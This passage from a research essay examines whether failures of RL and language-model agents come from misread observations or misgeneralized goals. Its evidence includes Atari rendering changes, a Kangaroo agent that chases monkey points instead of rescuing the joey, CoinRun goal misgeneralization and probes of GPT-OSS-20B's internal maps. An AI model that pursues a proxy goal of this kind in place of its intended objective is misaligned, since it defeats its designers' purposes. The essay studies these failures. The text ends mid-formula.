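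To expose the habit, the Lazy Enemy version of Pong breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. The opponent stands still from when it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Pong with six kinds of input and tested them on this version. They also tested all but the pixel agent with the opponent hidden. Scores range from −21, a total defeat, to 21, a perfect win.

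| Agent's input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects without background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Masks colored by object type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Separate mask for each object type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent that received a list of object properties, including positions, did worst. It had no image to misread, and the list included the ball, but the agent had evidently learned to act on the opponent's entry.

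All the agents could see the opponent during training, but most of those with masks learned to depend on it much less. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that masking, together with a network that looks for local patterns, draws the agent to the ball because the ball touches its paddle. I don't think this fully explains the difference, because the pixel agent has the same kind of network and Pong's background is almost plain. Whatever the reason, the form of the observation affected which habit the agent learned, as well as how well it could read the screen afterwards.

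Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents from several algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations were meant to be easier than the originals, but every kind of agent did worse on them overall. In a comparison with about 130 people on 15 of the games, the most robust pixel agent, IMPALA, still lost more than half its score on 10. The people improved on 13 and did clearly worse on only one, Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

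This comparison somewhat favors people. They played the original game first and then the variation for 15 minutes, so they could keep learning, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The researchers also picked games in which most agents got worse and in which they expected people to cope. These choices could exaggerate the gap, but they can't explain why an agent does much worse when its game gets easier.

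### Another goal, or lost objects

The agent may never have learned the goal its designers intended, only behavior that happened to earn points in the original game and failed when the pixels changed. Or it may have learned the right goal but could no longer recognize the objects it needed.

When only the appearance of a game changes, the evidence suggests that agents fail because they no longer recognize the objects. Gamrian and Goldberg restored the Breakout agent's score just by translating the changed frames back to their original appearance, and color changes hardly affect agents that receive objects instead of pixels. The recovered score doesn't prove that the agent had the right goal, however, because the translation would also restore any misleading cue it relied on, such as something other than the ball that usually moves with it.

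Kangaroo is the best evidence that agents learned a different goal from the one in the game's manual. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as many points as the rescue, and the trained agents fought monkeys. With the monkeys and their coconuts removed, the way to the joey was safe, but the agent scored nothing.

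That score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent trained without monkeys from the start also scored zero. The joey may have been too far away for either agent to find by trial and error. When the researchers let agents start on different floors, including some near the joey, the agents learned to reach it. The original agent certainly wasn't trying to rescue the joey in any useful sense, but it may also not have known how to reach it.

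The Pong result fits both readings well. *HackAtari* describes the agent as having learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which sounds like a different goal. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues write that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, so its goal may be to return the ball, but with a poor way of locating it. The result with the list of object properties rules out a failure to receive the ball's position, but not a failure to use it.

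Maps of the parts of the screen that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles. An observer would therefore think that the agent was playing properly, but the maps don't establish this.

In Amidar, the agent's standing still is little evidence of a rival goal, since an agent with one would presumably pursue it. Witty and colleagues also found that the altered states where the agent did worst produced internal activations far from any in training, and that it consistently overestimated how much reward it would get. This looks more like a failure to recognize the situation, though new graphics can't have caused the confusion, because the screen kept its usual style.

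### How far the likeness goes

Only the appearance experiments are relevant to format swaps in language models. In both cases, the game stays the same and the score falls when the rendering changes. Similar repairs also raised the score a great deal in both cases, without teaching the agent anything about playing. Gamrian and Goldberg gave an unchanged agent a familiar picture, and Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra a correct description of the board.

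The comparison with people applies less well to language models. A person would hardly care about a rectangle behind the bricks in Breakout, but would probably play worse if a map were replaced with 99 lines of coordinates. A language model's low score with such a list is therefore less strange than the Atari agent's collapse. Images and glyph grids make a fairer comparison, since a person could probably learn to use either quickly.

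The two kinds of agent differ most clearly in their training. An Atari network is trained on one renderer, so any other differs from everything it has seen. A language model has usually had no special training in either of the formats being compared, although it may have read far more JSON than glyph maps. A drop in its score from one format to another may therefore mean that the second format is harder to read, rather than that the model has moved outside its training.

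A language model also has more ways than an Atari network to recover from a changed format. Its prompt can explain the symbols and axes, and the model can restate the rules, copy out the map or work through a route before it acts. Qwen2.5VL-7B nearly tripled its success in a BabyAI task by drawing a map first. An Atari network passes the pixels through its layers once and outputs an action, so it can't check its reading or accept a correction in words. Reasoning before acting doesn't always help a language model, though, as Claude's search for an X showed.

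The size of the loss distinguishes Atari agents from language models less reliably. Language models often keep most of their score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when images replaced text in Sokoban and MiniGrid. But Sol scored close to zero with the coordinate list in Craftax, and the Freeway agent kept most of its score when the cars changed color.

I would use the Atari results as a warning that an agent that plays a game well can still score nothing when the game is drawn in an unfamiliar way. They don't help much in explaining why a language model misreads a map, because the Atari failures most likely came from long training on a single renderer, which language models usually haven't had.

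### Language models trained on one prompt format

Researchers can supply the missing cause by training a language model on a game in one format. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, using small models, mainly versions of Flan-T5 and GPT-Neo with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models played BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words, and TWC-Medium, a set of household tasks. The researchers trained them with PPO for 500,000 steps.

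Each prompt listed the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory. The researchers wrote each one in four ways: with line breaks between the parts, with the parts in another order, with tags like those on a web page, and as a natural-language paraphrase. They trained some models only on the line-break version and tested them on all four.

In the household tasks, both Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the format they had trained on, up from at most 45% before training. The paraphrase lowered success by about 30%, and so did the tags in BabyAI-Text. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, by analogy with Song and colleagues' work on trained agents that rely on irrelevant parts of an image.

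Training on one format recreates part of the Atari pattern. The model plays best in the format it was trained on, and superficial changes to that format lower its performance considerably. But performance didn't collapse as it did in Breakout. If the Flan-T5 models still succeeded about 60% of the time with the paraphrase, they were well above their level before training. Much of what they learned in one format must have carried over to the other, perhaps because they could already understand both.

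The changes were also milder than a swap between a grid and a coordinate list, because they mostly rearranged or reworded the same text. Agentick trained a Qwen3.5-4B model on ASCII grids, and a harder test would be to run that model on the prose versions of the same tasks and see whether its score falls back to the untrained level or below it. However, the model learned by copying moves, not from reward.

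Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts. Two different situations in the same format had almost identical representations (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum), while the same situation in two formats scored only about 0.4 to 0.55. The figures were nearly the same before training, so training did not create this pattern. They also stayed the same after training on all four formats, even though that made success much more even across formats. Grouping prompts by format therefore can't by itself explain why a model fails on an unfamiliar format.

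Making the representations more similar did help, though. The researchers trained models to play in one format and added a term to the training objective that rewarded similar representations of the same situation across all four formats. On a fifth format, absent from training, the 78-million-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training on all four. The two larger models gained 6 and 10 points. The same method raised accuracy on questions about how many objects were in a given place from 13%, after training on one format alone, to 52%.

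## Why a misread map can look like a different goal

An agent's moves depend on both its goal and where it believes things are, but an observer sees only the moves. An agent that walks to a key instead of the exit may want the key, or it may want the exit and believe it is at the key's location. Similarly, when the Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle, that could have been their goal or just a poor way of finding the ball.

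### Working back from a walk to a goal

Planning turns a goal into a route. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes inverse planning, which infers a goal from a route. An observer gives each possible goal a prior probability, works out how likely the observed route would be if the agent had that goal, and updates the probabilities accordingly.

The simplest version assumes that the agent sees the maze as it is. To allow for misreading, the observer has to consider every way in which the agent might have read the map:

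P(g | a) ∝ P(g) · Σₘ P(m) · P(a | g, m)

Here g is a goal, a is the observed actions, and m is one possible reading of the map, which may be the correct one. P(m) is the probability of that reading, and P(a | g, m) is the probability that an agent would take those actions if it had goal g and believed m. A goal can therefore fit the evidence by explaining the moves either on the true map or on a false map that the agent could easily have believed.

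The observation format affects P(m). If the agent reads a format well, nearly all the probability falls on the true map, and the formula reduces to ordinary inverse planning. False maps get a large share of the probability when the agent reads the format badly, and many goals can then explain the same walk.

### The same walk in two formats

Suppose that a room contains an exit and a key that opens nothing. The hypotheses "wants the key" and "wants the exit" start out equally likely, and an agent that wants the key walks to it with probability 0.9. In a format that is hard to read, an agent that wants the exit mistakes the key for the exit 40% of the time and then walks to it. When it reads the map correctly, it never does. The sum for the exit-seeker is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so after one walk to the key

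P(wants the key) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

In an easier format, the exit-seeker makes this mistake only 5% of the time, and the same walk gives 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.95. An observer who ignored the format would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

Even 0.69 may be too high, because a key-seeker can misread the map too. If it also confuses the key with the exit 40% of the time, it reaches the key only 60% of the time, and the posterior falls to 0.60. If both agents confused the two objects half the time, the walk would provide no evidence about which goal the agent had.

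The prior matters as well. A language-model agent usually has instructions to reach the exit, so an observer might give the hypothesis that its goal is the key a prior of only 0.1. With the original error rates, one walk to the key raises that probability to 0.20 in the hard format and 0.67 in the easy one. The observer would still consider a misreading more likely in the hard format, but a different goal more likely in the easy one.

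These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Arghal and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, but calculating a posterior also requires knowing how often an agent that is trying to reach the exit picks up such a key by mistake.

### When repeating the test adds nothing

Three walks to the key are stronger evidence of a key-seeking goal than one only if the agent's errors can vary between runs. If errors are independent, three walks in the hard format have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 for a key-seeker and 0.4³ = 0.064 for an exit-seeker, which raises the posterior probability of key-seeking from 0.69 after one walk to 0.92. But if each agent repeats its first move whenever it sees the same grid, the second and third walks are certain once the first has happened, whichever goal the agent has, so the posterior stays at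 0.69 however many runs there are.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave two different descriptions of the same image but rarely of the same text board, so repeated runs would add some information with images and less with text.

Testing an agent on new layouts usually does more to distinguish a misread map from a different goal than repeating the same layout, but this depends on the error. An agent that is trying to reach the exit but has the y axis upside down heads for the mirror image of the exit. It ends up at the key only if the key happens to be there, so moving the key exposes the mistake. An agent that mixes up two legend entries and takes K for the exit walks to the key in every layout. It would look as if it wanted the key however many grids were tested, and only a change of symbols or format would reveal the error.

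### If any error is allowed, any goal fits

The formula requires a value for P(m), which can't be inferred from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. For a grid agent, the planner includes how the agent reads the map. Their first theorem holds that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior.

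The same is true of misreadings if they can change at every step. For any move an agent makes, there is a map on which the exit lies one cell in that direction, so an observer who allows any misreading at any moment can describe every possible walk as a search for the exit.

One might hope to rule out such explanations because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

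- an agent that wants nothing, with a planner that outputs the observed behavior anyway
- an agent that gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, with a planner that takes the best immediate action
- an agent that gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, with a planner that takes the worst immediate action

For every sensible explanation of an agent's behavior, another of about the same length predicts the same behavior but reverses both the goal and the quality of the planning. For example, an agent that wants to reach the exit and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the exit and always chooses the worst move for avoiding it.

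The proofs cover the absurd pairs and the mirror images. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are varied and people have long failed to find a simple theory of them. This argument is weaker for a language model in a small grid, where a researcher can list plausible misreadings, such as swapped axes or miscounted columns, and test how often each occurs.

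The theorem limits what an observer can learn from a format swap alone. The swap gives the observer two behaviors, one per format, and the goal is presumably the same in both. But any goal is compatible with both behaviors, because one planner would produce the first from that goal and another would produce the second. The swap helps only if the observer also assumes something about the planners, for example that the agent plans equally well in both formats but reads one of them better. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observing behavior can't establish them.

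Asking the agent to describe the board supports such an assumption but can't replace it. The description is also behavior, and it is evidence about a misreading only if the agent reports what it believes and acts on that same belief.

#### Ordinary ambiguity and the worse kind

Even when an agent makes no errors, different goals can produce the same behavior. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) calls this a classical insight of inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behavior. An observer can in principle resolve the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. Arghal and colleagues say this requires an agent that sees everything, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model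 agents. An agent that misreads its map fails to maximize its utility perfectly and to generalize perfectly, even when the whole board is in the prompt.

#### What a few assumptions can achieve

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that an observer who restricts the possible errors can infer an agent's goals and false beliefs together. In one of their grid worlds, an agent takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. It may have been avoiding a tempting donut shop on the short route, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The route is good evidence that the agent likes noodles if it firmly believed the noodle shop was open, and no evidence of this otherwise.

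Allowing for systematic errors can reverse the obvious conclusion. In another example, the agent chose the donut shop in two of three episodes. A model that allowed for agents giving in to temptation when a treat is close still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without this possibility inferred a preference for donuts and treated the one café visit as noise.

This works because Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors were possible and gave them prior probabilities, the information that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. Their agents have false beliefs about things they haven't seen yet, but unlike a language model that misreads its map, they update correctly when a new observation arrives. A language model can have the wall in its prompt and still misread the way as clear. To cover this case, Evans and colleagues' model would need an agent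 that updates on a garbled version of what it sees.

### When the observer doesn't know the agent's model of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. They start with an assumption they call grounding, which means that in environments where the observer has watched the agent, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects.

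Even a grounded agent can be unpredictable in a new setting. In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows how each works in its usual patients. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything an observer has seen. In one, the first treatment would help 80% of the new patients and the second 20%. In the other, the first would help 40% and the second 80%. An AI whose only goal is healthy patients could choose either treatment, depending on which model it used, and an observer who assumed the wrong model might conclude that it had a different goal.

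They measure the remaining uncertainty with a preference gap, which is how much more utility the agent expects from one decision than from another, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a decision only if another one beats it in every model that fits the data. In the example, the gap could be as low as −0.4 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. If the agent's beliefs may also deviate slightly from the truth, these limits drop to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent may have a goal with no known relation to the one the observer measures, its behavior puts no limit on the gap.

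Grounding is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has trained for a long time in one environment, but it is doubtful for a language model that has just received an unfamiliar rendering of a game. If the model misreads a wall, it will have a false belief about what its next step will do. Grounding can vary with the format. GPT-5.6 Sol described text boards far more accurately than images, so an observer could treat it as approximately grounded with text but not with images. However, correct descriptions don't guarantee correct predictions of what a move will do.

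Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't rule out any decision if the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but nobody specifies how. This theorem doesn't apply to every format swap, because a good legend specifies what has changed and the game's rules stay the same. It more closely fits a coordinate list given without the direction of the y axis.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) works in the opposite direction, from behavior to beliefs. It gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's model of the world with bounded error. The algorithm doesn't require the agent to act optimally on its beliefs, but the agent's behavior has to be highly consistent with a single model. An agent that reads the same image differently from one answer to the next may not meet this condition.

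### Wanting something and being able to get it

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent pursues a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this goal" predicts its behavior well. For example, a mouse counts as pursuing cheese if it keeps moving towards it rather than wandering at random.

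Rajcic and Søgaard object that such measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. A stone that craved cheese would behave like any other stone. If one of two mice in a maze moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or "simply bad at picking up scent". The second possibility is essentially a misreading. They mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that could help, because it first measures what an agent can do and then compares its behavior with the best it could achieve.

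One paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of its evidence comes from up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial tasks. Classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each network had learned. This is thin support for a claim about goals in general, because the networks sorted points and did not act, and another classifier might have succeeded.

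Even if "wants the key" and "wants the exit but misreads the map" are only ways of describing an agent, they predict different behavior when the format becomes easier to read, because only the agent that wants the exit should stop walking to the key. An observer can prefer the description that predicts better without deciding whether goals are real.

### Competence is not proof of a different goal

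Another way to tell a different goal from an error is to check whether the agent still acts skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization this way. An agent trained for one goal earns little reward in a new situation, but still acts capably and appears to optimize for something else. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible.

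Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They describe the agent as having learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

Skilful running shows that the agent recognized the obstacles, but not that it recognized the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would be a misreading. Retained competence therefore rules out general confusion, but an agent can read most of a scene correctly and still misread the one object that matters.

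Their other results don't settle the question for CoinRun. The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave nearly the same values with and without a coin in view. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, which could mean that it learned to pursue coins or that it learned to recognize them in unusual places.

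Langosco and colleagues also made the definition precise and tested it in a grid world. They compared whether a route was better explained by an agent trying to reach some square or by a device following fixed habits without a goal. When a simulated agent kept walking to where its goal had been in training, the estimated probability that it was goal-directed was 0.9999. When an agent got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07.

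The test distinguishes purposeful from aimless walking, but its hypotheses don't include false beliefs. An agent that wants to reach the real goal but wrongly believes the goal is still in its old place would take the same route and get the same 0.9999, so the test would identify the old square as the agent's goal.

Both kinds of failure can also occur in one episode. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, but it had learned in training to collect keys. At test time it gathered far more keys than it could use, which looks like a different goal. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen. These only displayed its inventory, so it seems to have misread the picture as well.

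*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason why the two failures overlap. It deals with agents that propose their own targets and estimate which ones they can reach. A false belief that a target is reachable makes the agent both plan badly and choose the wrong target. Correcting such beliefs should reduce both failures.

Improving the agent's knowledge may still help to tell a misread map from a different goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of the world should make fewer incompetent mistakes but may do more harm if its goal is wrong, because it pursues that goal more competently. A better format should have a similar effect. If both agents in the earlier example confuse the key with the exit 40% of the time, and a new format cuts this to 5%, the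 exit-seeker's visits to the key fall from 40% to 5%, while the key-seeker's rise from 60% to 95%.

### When the label names the goal

This prediction assumes that the new format changes only how well the agent reads. Many formats also rename the objects, which can cause the opposite error, in which an agent without the intended goal appears to pursue it.

Suppose a map's legend labels the exit "goal". An agent that understands the task walks there, but so does an agent that heads for anything with that name. If each does so with probability 0.9, reaching the exit gives no evidence about which kind of agent it is. If the exit instead has a neutral symbol that only the rules explain, the agent that follows names might reach it only a quarter of the time. Assuming the other agent still succeeds with probability 0.9 and both kinds are equally likely at the start, a walk to the exit would raise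 the probability that the agent understands the task from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.25) = 0.78.

The word "key" can mislead in the same way. A language model's training data includes many stories and game guides in which picking up a key is a good idea. If the model walks to a useless K because the legend calls it a key, it may be completing a familiar pattern rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Renaming the object "pebble" would test this without moving anything on the board.

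Trained agents also follow cues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In training, "reach the line" and "reach something yellow" had always led to the same place, so no one could tell from the agent's success in training which of the two it had learned.

Rajcic and Søgaard might still accept that such an agent has its goal. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they argue that it can still be directed towards cheese. That is reasonable as long as everything yellow in the maze is cheese. If the maze also contains a lemon, an observer who expects the mouse to go for the cheese may be wrong. An accurate, well-labelled format can hide this problem completely, because the label and the goal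 are always in the same cell.

### Would an agent with a real goal notice its mistake?

The argument so far has assumed that misreading has nothing to do with what an agent wants, which is open to a serious objection. A visitor who really wants to find a museum but keeps arriving at a car park will look at the map again. Similarly, an agent that really wanted the exit would notice that it kept bumping into walls, suspect its reading, and redraw the map or check its coordinates. On this view, if the agent doesn't do so and its success depends on how the board is drawn, its goal is weak. Format sensitivity would then be evidence about goals as well as a nuisance in measuring them.

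The objection is that the formula should use P(m | g) instead of P(m), because an agent with a strong goal corrects some of its errors. If an exit-seeker corrected three quarters of its misreadings in the hard format, it would walk to the key only 10% of the time, and a single walk to the key would give a posterior of 0.90, instead of 0.69, that the key was the agent's goal. Qwen2.5VL-7B's gains from drawing maps in one BabyAI task give the objection some support, because they suggest that the model had the means to do better but rarely used them without prompting.

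But noticing a mistake is also a skill, and an agent may lack it however strong its goal is. The visitor knows what a museum looks like, but an agent that has taken K for the exit symbol may see nothing wrong when it arrives at K. If it checks by rereading the same map, it may repeat the error. Some harnesses show only the current observation, so the agent can't see that its last move failed. Drawing a map can even hurt performance, as it did for Qwen2.5VL-7B on an easier BabyAI task.

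This reply goes too far if every failure to check counts as a missing skill, because then no behavior could show that a goal is weak. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem. Anyone who makes the reply has to show that the agent can't notice or repair its mistake.

GPT-5.6 Sol's response to correct facts in Sokoban can't settle this. The researchers supplied those facts, so we can't tell from the result whether Sol would have looked for them.

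An experimenter could decide between the objection and the reply by giving the agent a tool that redraws the board in a format it reads well. Each use would use up one step, and every failed move would be reported clearly. A separate test would first confirm that the agent understands these reports, can use the tool and describes the redrawn board correctly. The agent would then play in the hard format, free to use the tool or not. If it kept walking into walls without ever using the tool, limited competence would not explain this well, and the objection would gain support. If it used the tool after a few failed moves and then reached the exit, the earlier errors would look like misreadings by an agent that wanted to get there. If it redrew the board, described it correctly and still walked to the key, a wish for the key would explain the walk better than misreading or a weak goal would.

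## Experiments that try to separate misreading from goals

Arghal and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate misreading from goals by comparing an agent's moves with the board it apparently believed it was on. Three other studies help with parts of the problem by measuring an agent's abilities separately from its behavior, offering a similar task as text and on a screen, or leaving out the goal.

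### Walking to a goal on a fully visible board

Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on square boards with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells and six wall densities, from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). They generated ten boards for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and the agent played each board ten times. A run failed if the agent used up its limit of 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest path.

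The format was about as easy to read as a text grid can be. The researchers gave each cell its own token, numbered the rows and columns, and included a legend and a worked example in the prompt. They set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it did not finish reasoning on large, dense boards, even with 10,000 tokens.

On the smallest boards 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. In full mazes only 66.6% were.

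#### Turning the board around

Arghal and colleagues also rotated, reflected and transposed each board, and swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of boards, neither the success rate nor the share of optimal moves changed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.18). They conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

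I think this test is weaker than it looks. If the original boards favor no direction, rotating all of them produces another set of random boards. An agent that ignores the board and always walks right does well when the goal happens to lie to the right and badly otherwise, so on average it does equally well on both sets. An agent that reads the y axis upside down would pass for the same reason.

Comparing individual moves would reveal more, because the agent that always walks right would keep doing so after the board is rotated 90 degrees. An agent that reads the board correctly should rotate its moves by the same angle, at least where only one move is optimal.

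#### A key that opens nothing

When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. On other boards with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

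The 75% is less striking than it sounds, because many wrong moves lead toward the key by chance. If the goal is up and to the right, both wrong directions lead toward a key that is down and to the left, but neither leads toward a key that is also up and to the right. Averaged over all such arrangements on an open board, about half of randomly chosen wrong moves would lead toward the key. The 75% may also rest on a small number of wrong moves, since 97.2% of the agent's moves on these boards were optimal.

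The boards with two routes give a clearer comparison because an agent with no preference should take each route half the time. But an agent might prefer one route for a reason other than the key. The researchers ran the same boards without the key, which could have shown such a preference, but they report only how much the paths overlapped, not how often the agent took the route where the key had been.

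The prompt for these experiments includes the rule that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door, and marks this rule as important. An agent that wrongly believed there was a door on the board would therefore have a good reason to fetch the key. Asking the agent whether the board contained a door would distinguish this misreading from an attraction to keys themselves.

### Scoring moves on the decoded map

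To find out how the agent represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations after it had read the prompt but before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They then applied the probe to every cell to produce the decoded map.

A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. On boards where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps often showed several neighboring cells as the agent or the goal, and they showed walls poorly. The most likely positions for the agent and goal, though, were less than two cells from the true ones on average, even on the largest boards.

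At each step, the researchers calculated the optimal moves on both the true board and the decoded map. Their central measure is the recovery rate:

recovery = P(move is optimal on the decoded map | move is wrong on the true board)

The average was 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

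The 57.9% is a plain average over the five board sizes, and it hides large differences between open boards and mazes:

| Wall density | Moves wrong on the true board | Share of these that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Recovery was lowest in full mazes, where the agent made mistakes most often.

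#### How much recovery to expect by chance

A wrong move can fit the decoded map even if the agent never believed in that map. Suppose that the probe places the goal one row too low:

```
true board      decoded map
. . . .         . . . .
. A . G         . A . .
. . . .         . . . G
```

Only "right" is optimal on the true board, but "right" and "down" are both optimal on the decoded map. An agent that reads the board perfectly but occasionally makes a random wrong move will go up, down or left, so the one third of its errors that go down will count as recovered.

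In a maze without loops, every cell has exactly one optimal move. If the decoded map recommends a different move, a wrong move chosen at random matches that recommendation a third of the time. Matches are more frequent if the agent never walks into walls, because in a corridor the only wrong move that doesn't hit a wall is turning back. The 37.4% match rate for full mazes could therefore be close to chance, but the 88.4% rate at density 0.2 is much harder to explain by chance.

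However, the match between wrong moves and the decoded map might come from the probe itself. Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's upcoming moves from the same pre-reasoning activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the activations contain some information about the plan. Most moves in the probe's training data presumably led toward the goal, so the map probe may have learned to treat a planned move down as a sign that the goal is below. It would then place the goal in whichever direction the agent was about to move, and wrong moves would fit the decoded map even if the agent had no false belief about the board.

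Arghal and colleagues report no chance baseline. They could get one by scoring the same wrong moves on decoded maps from other boards of the same size, or on the true board with the goal shifted by the probe's typical error. They could also train the probe on activations from prompts that show the board but ask for something else, such as the number of walls, to keep the model's plan from influencing the decoded map.

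#### The reverse comparison

Their appendix reports the reverse measure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true board. This share was 86.6% on 7 × 7 boards and 61.1% on 15 × 15 boards, compared with recovery of 48.3% and 60.1% on the same boards. On small boards, the true board explained moves that were wrong on the decoded map much better than the decoded map explained the agent's mistakes. This difference nearly disappeared on the largest boards.

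Averaged over board sizes, 86.9% of all moves were optimal on the true board and 82.5% were optimal on the map decoded by the probe. An agent that planned well on a false map should make more moves that are optimal on the decoded map than on the true board, provided the probe recovered the false map accurately.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from reducing a blurry decoded map to one position each for the agent and goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true board. But extra candidates raise the fit whatever the agent believes, because each one can make another move count as optimal. A fair comparison would add the same number of candidates, at similar distances, to the true board.

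#### Changing what the probe reads

If the agent acts on the map that the probe decodes, changing that map should change its move. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one board into a run on another. The two boards differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and no move was optimal on both. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts on 7 × 7 boards.

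Patching all layers together changed the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. The maps were decoded from a different position, the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins. Because the model can still attend to the grid while it reasons, the layout decoded from the prompt's end may be a by-product that the agent hardly uses. Arghal and colleagues do not settle whether that layout affects the move, and they suggest that the information may be spread over many layers.

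The probe's accuracy in decoding the board also fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned. This could mean that the agent no longer needed the map, or that its belief had changed while it was deciding. Its written reasoning might show which, since a model often names the positions it is working with.

All of these experiments used one text format. Trying a second format would be a strong test of the main claim. If errors in the decoded map cause the wrong moves, a format that gives a more accurate decoded map should also lead to fewer wrong moves. The results show that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain a rough layout of the board. They suggest that misreading causes some errors on fairly open boards, but they provide little evidence about the mazes, where the agent went wrong most often.

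### Comparing performance with measured abilities

The method that Rajcic and Søgaard mention, which compares an agent's behavior with the best its abilities allow, comes from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025). They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

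GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

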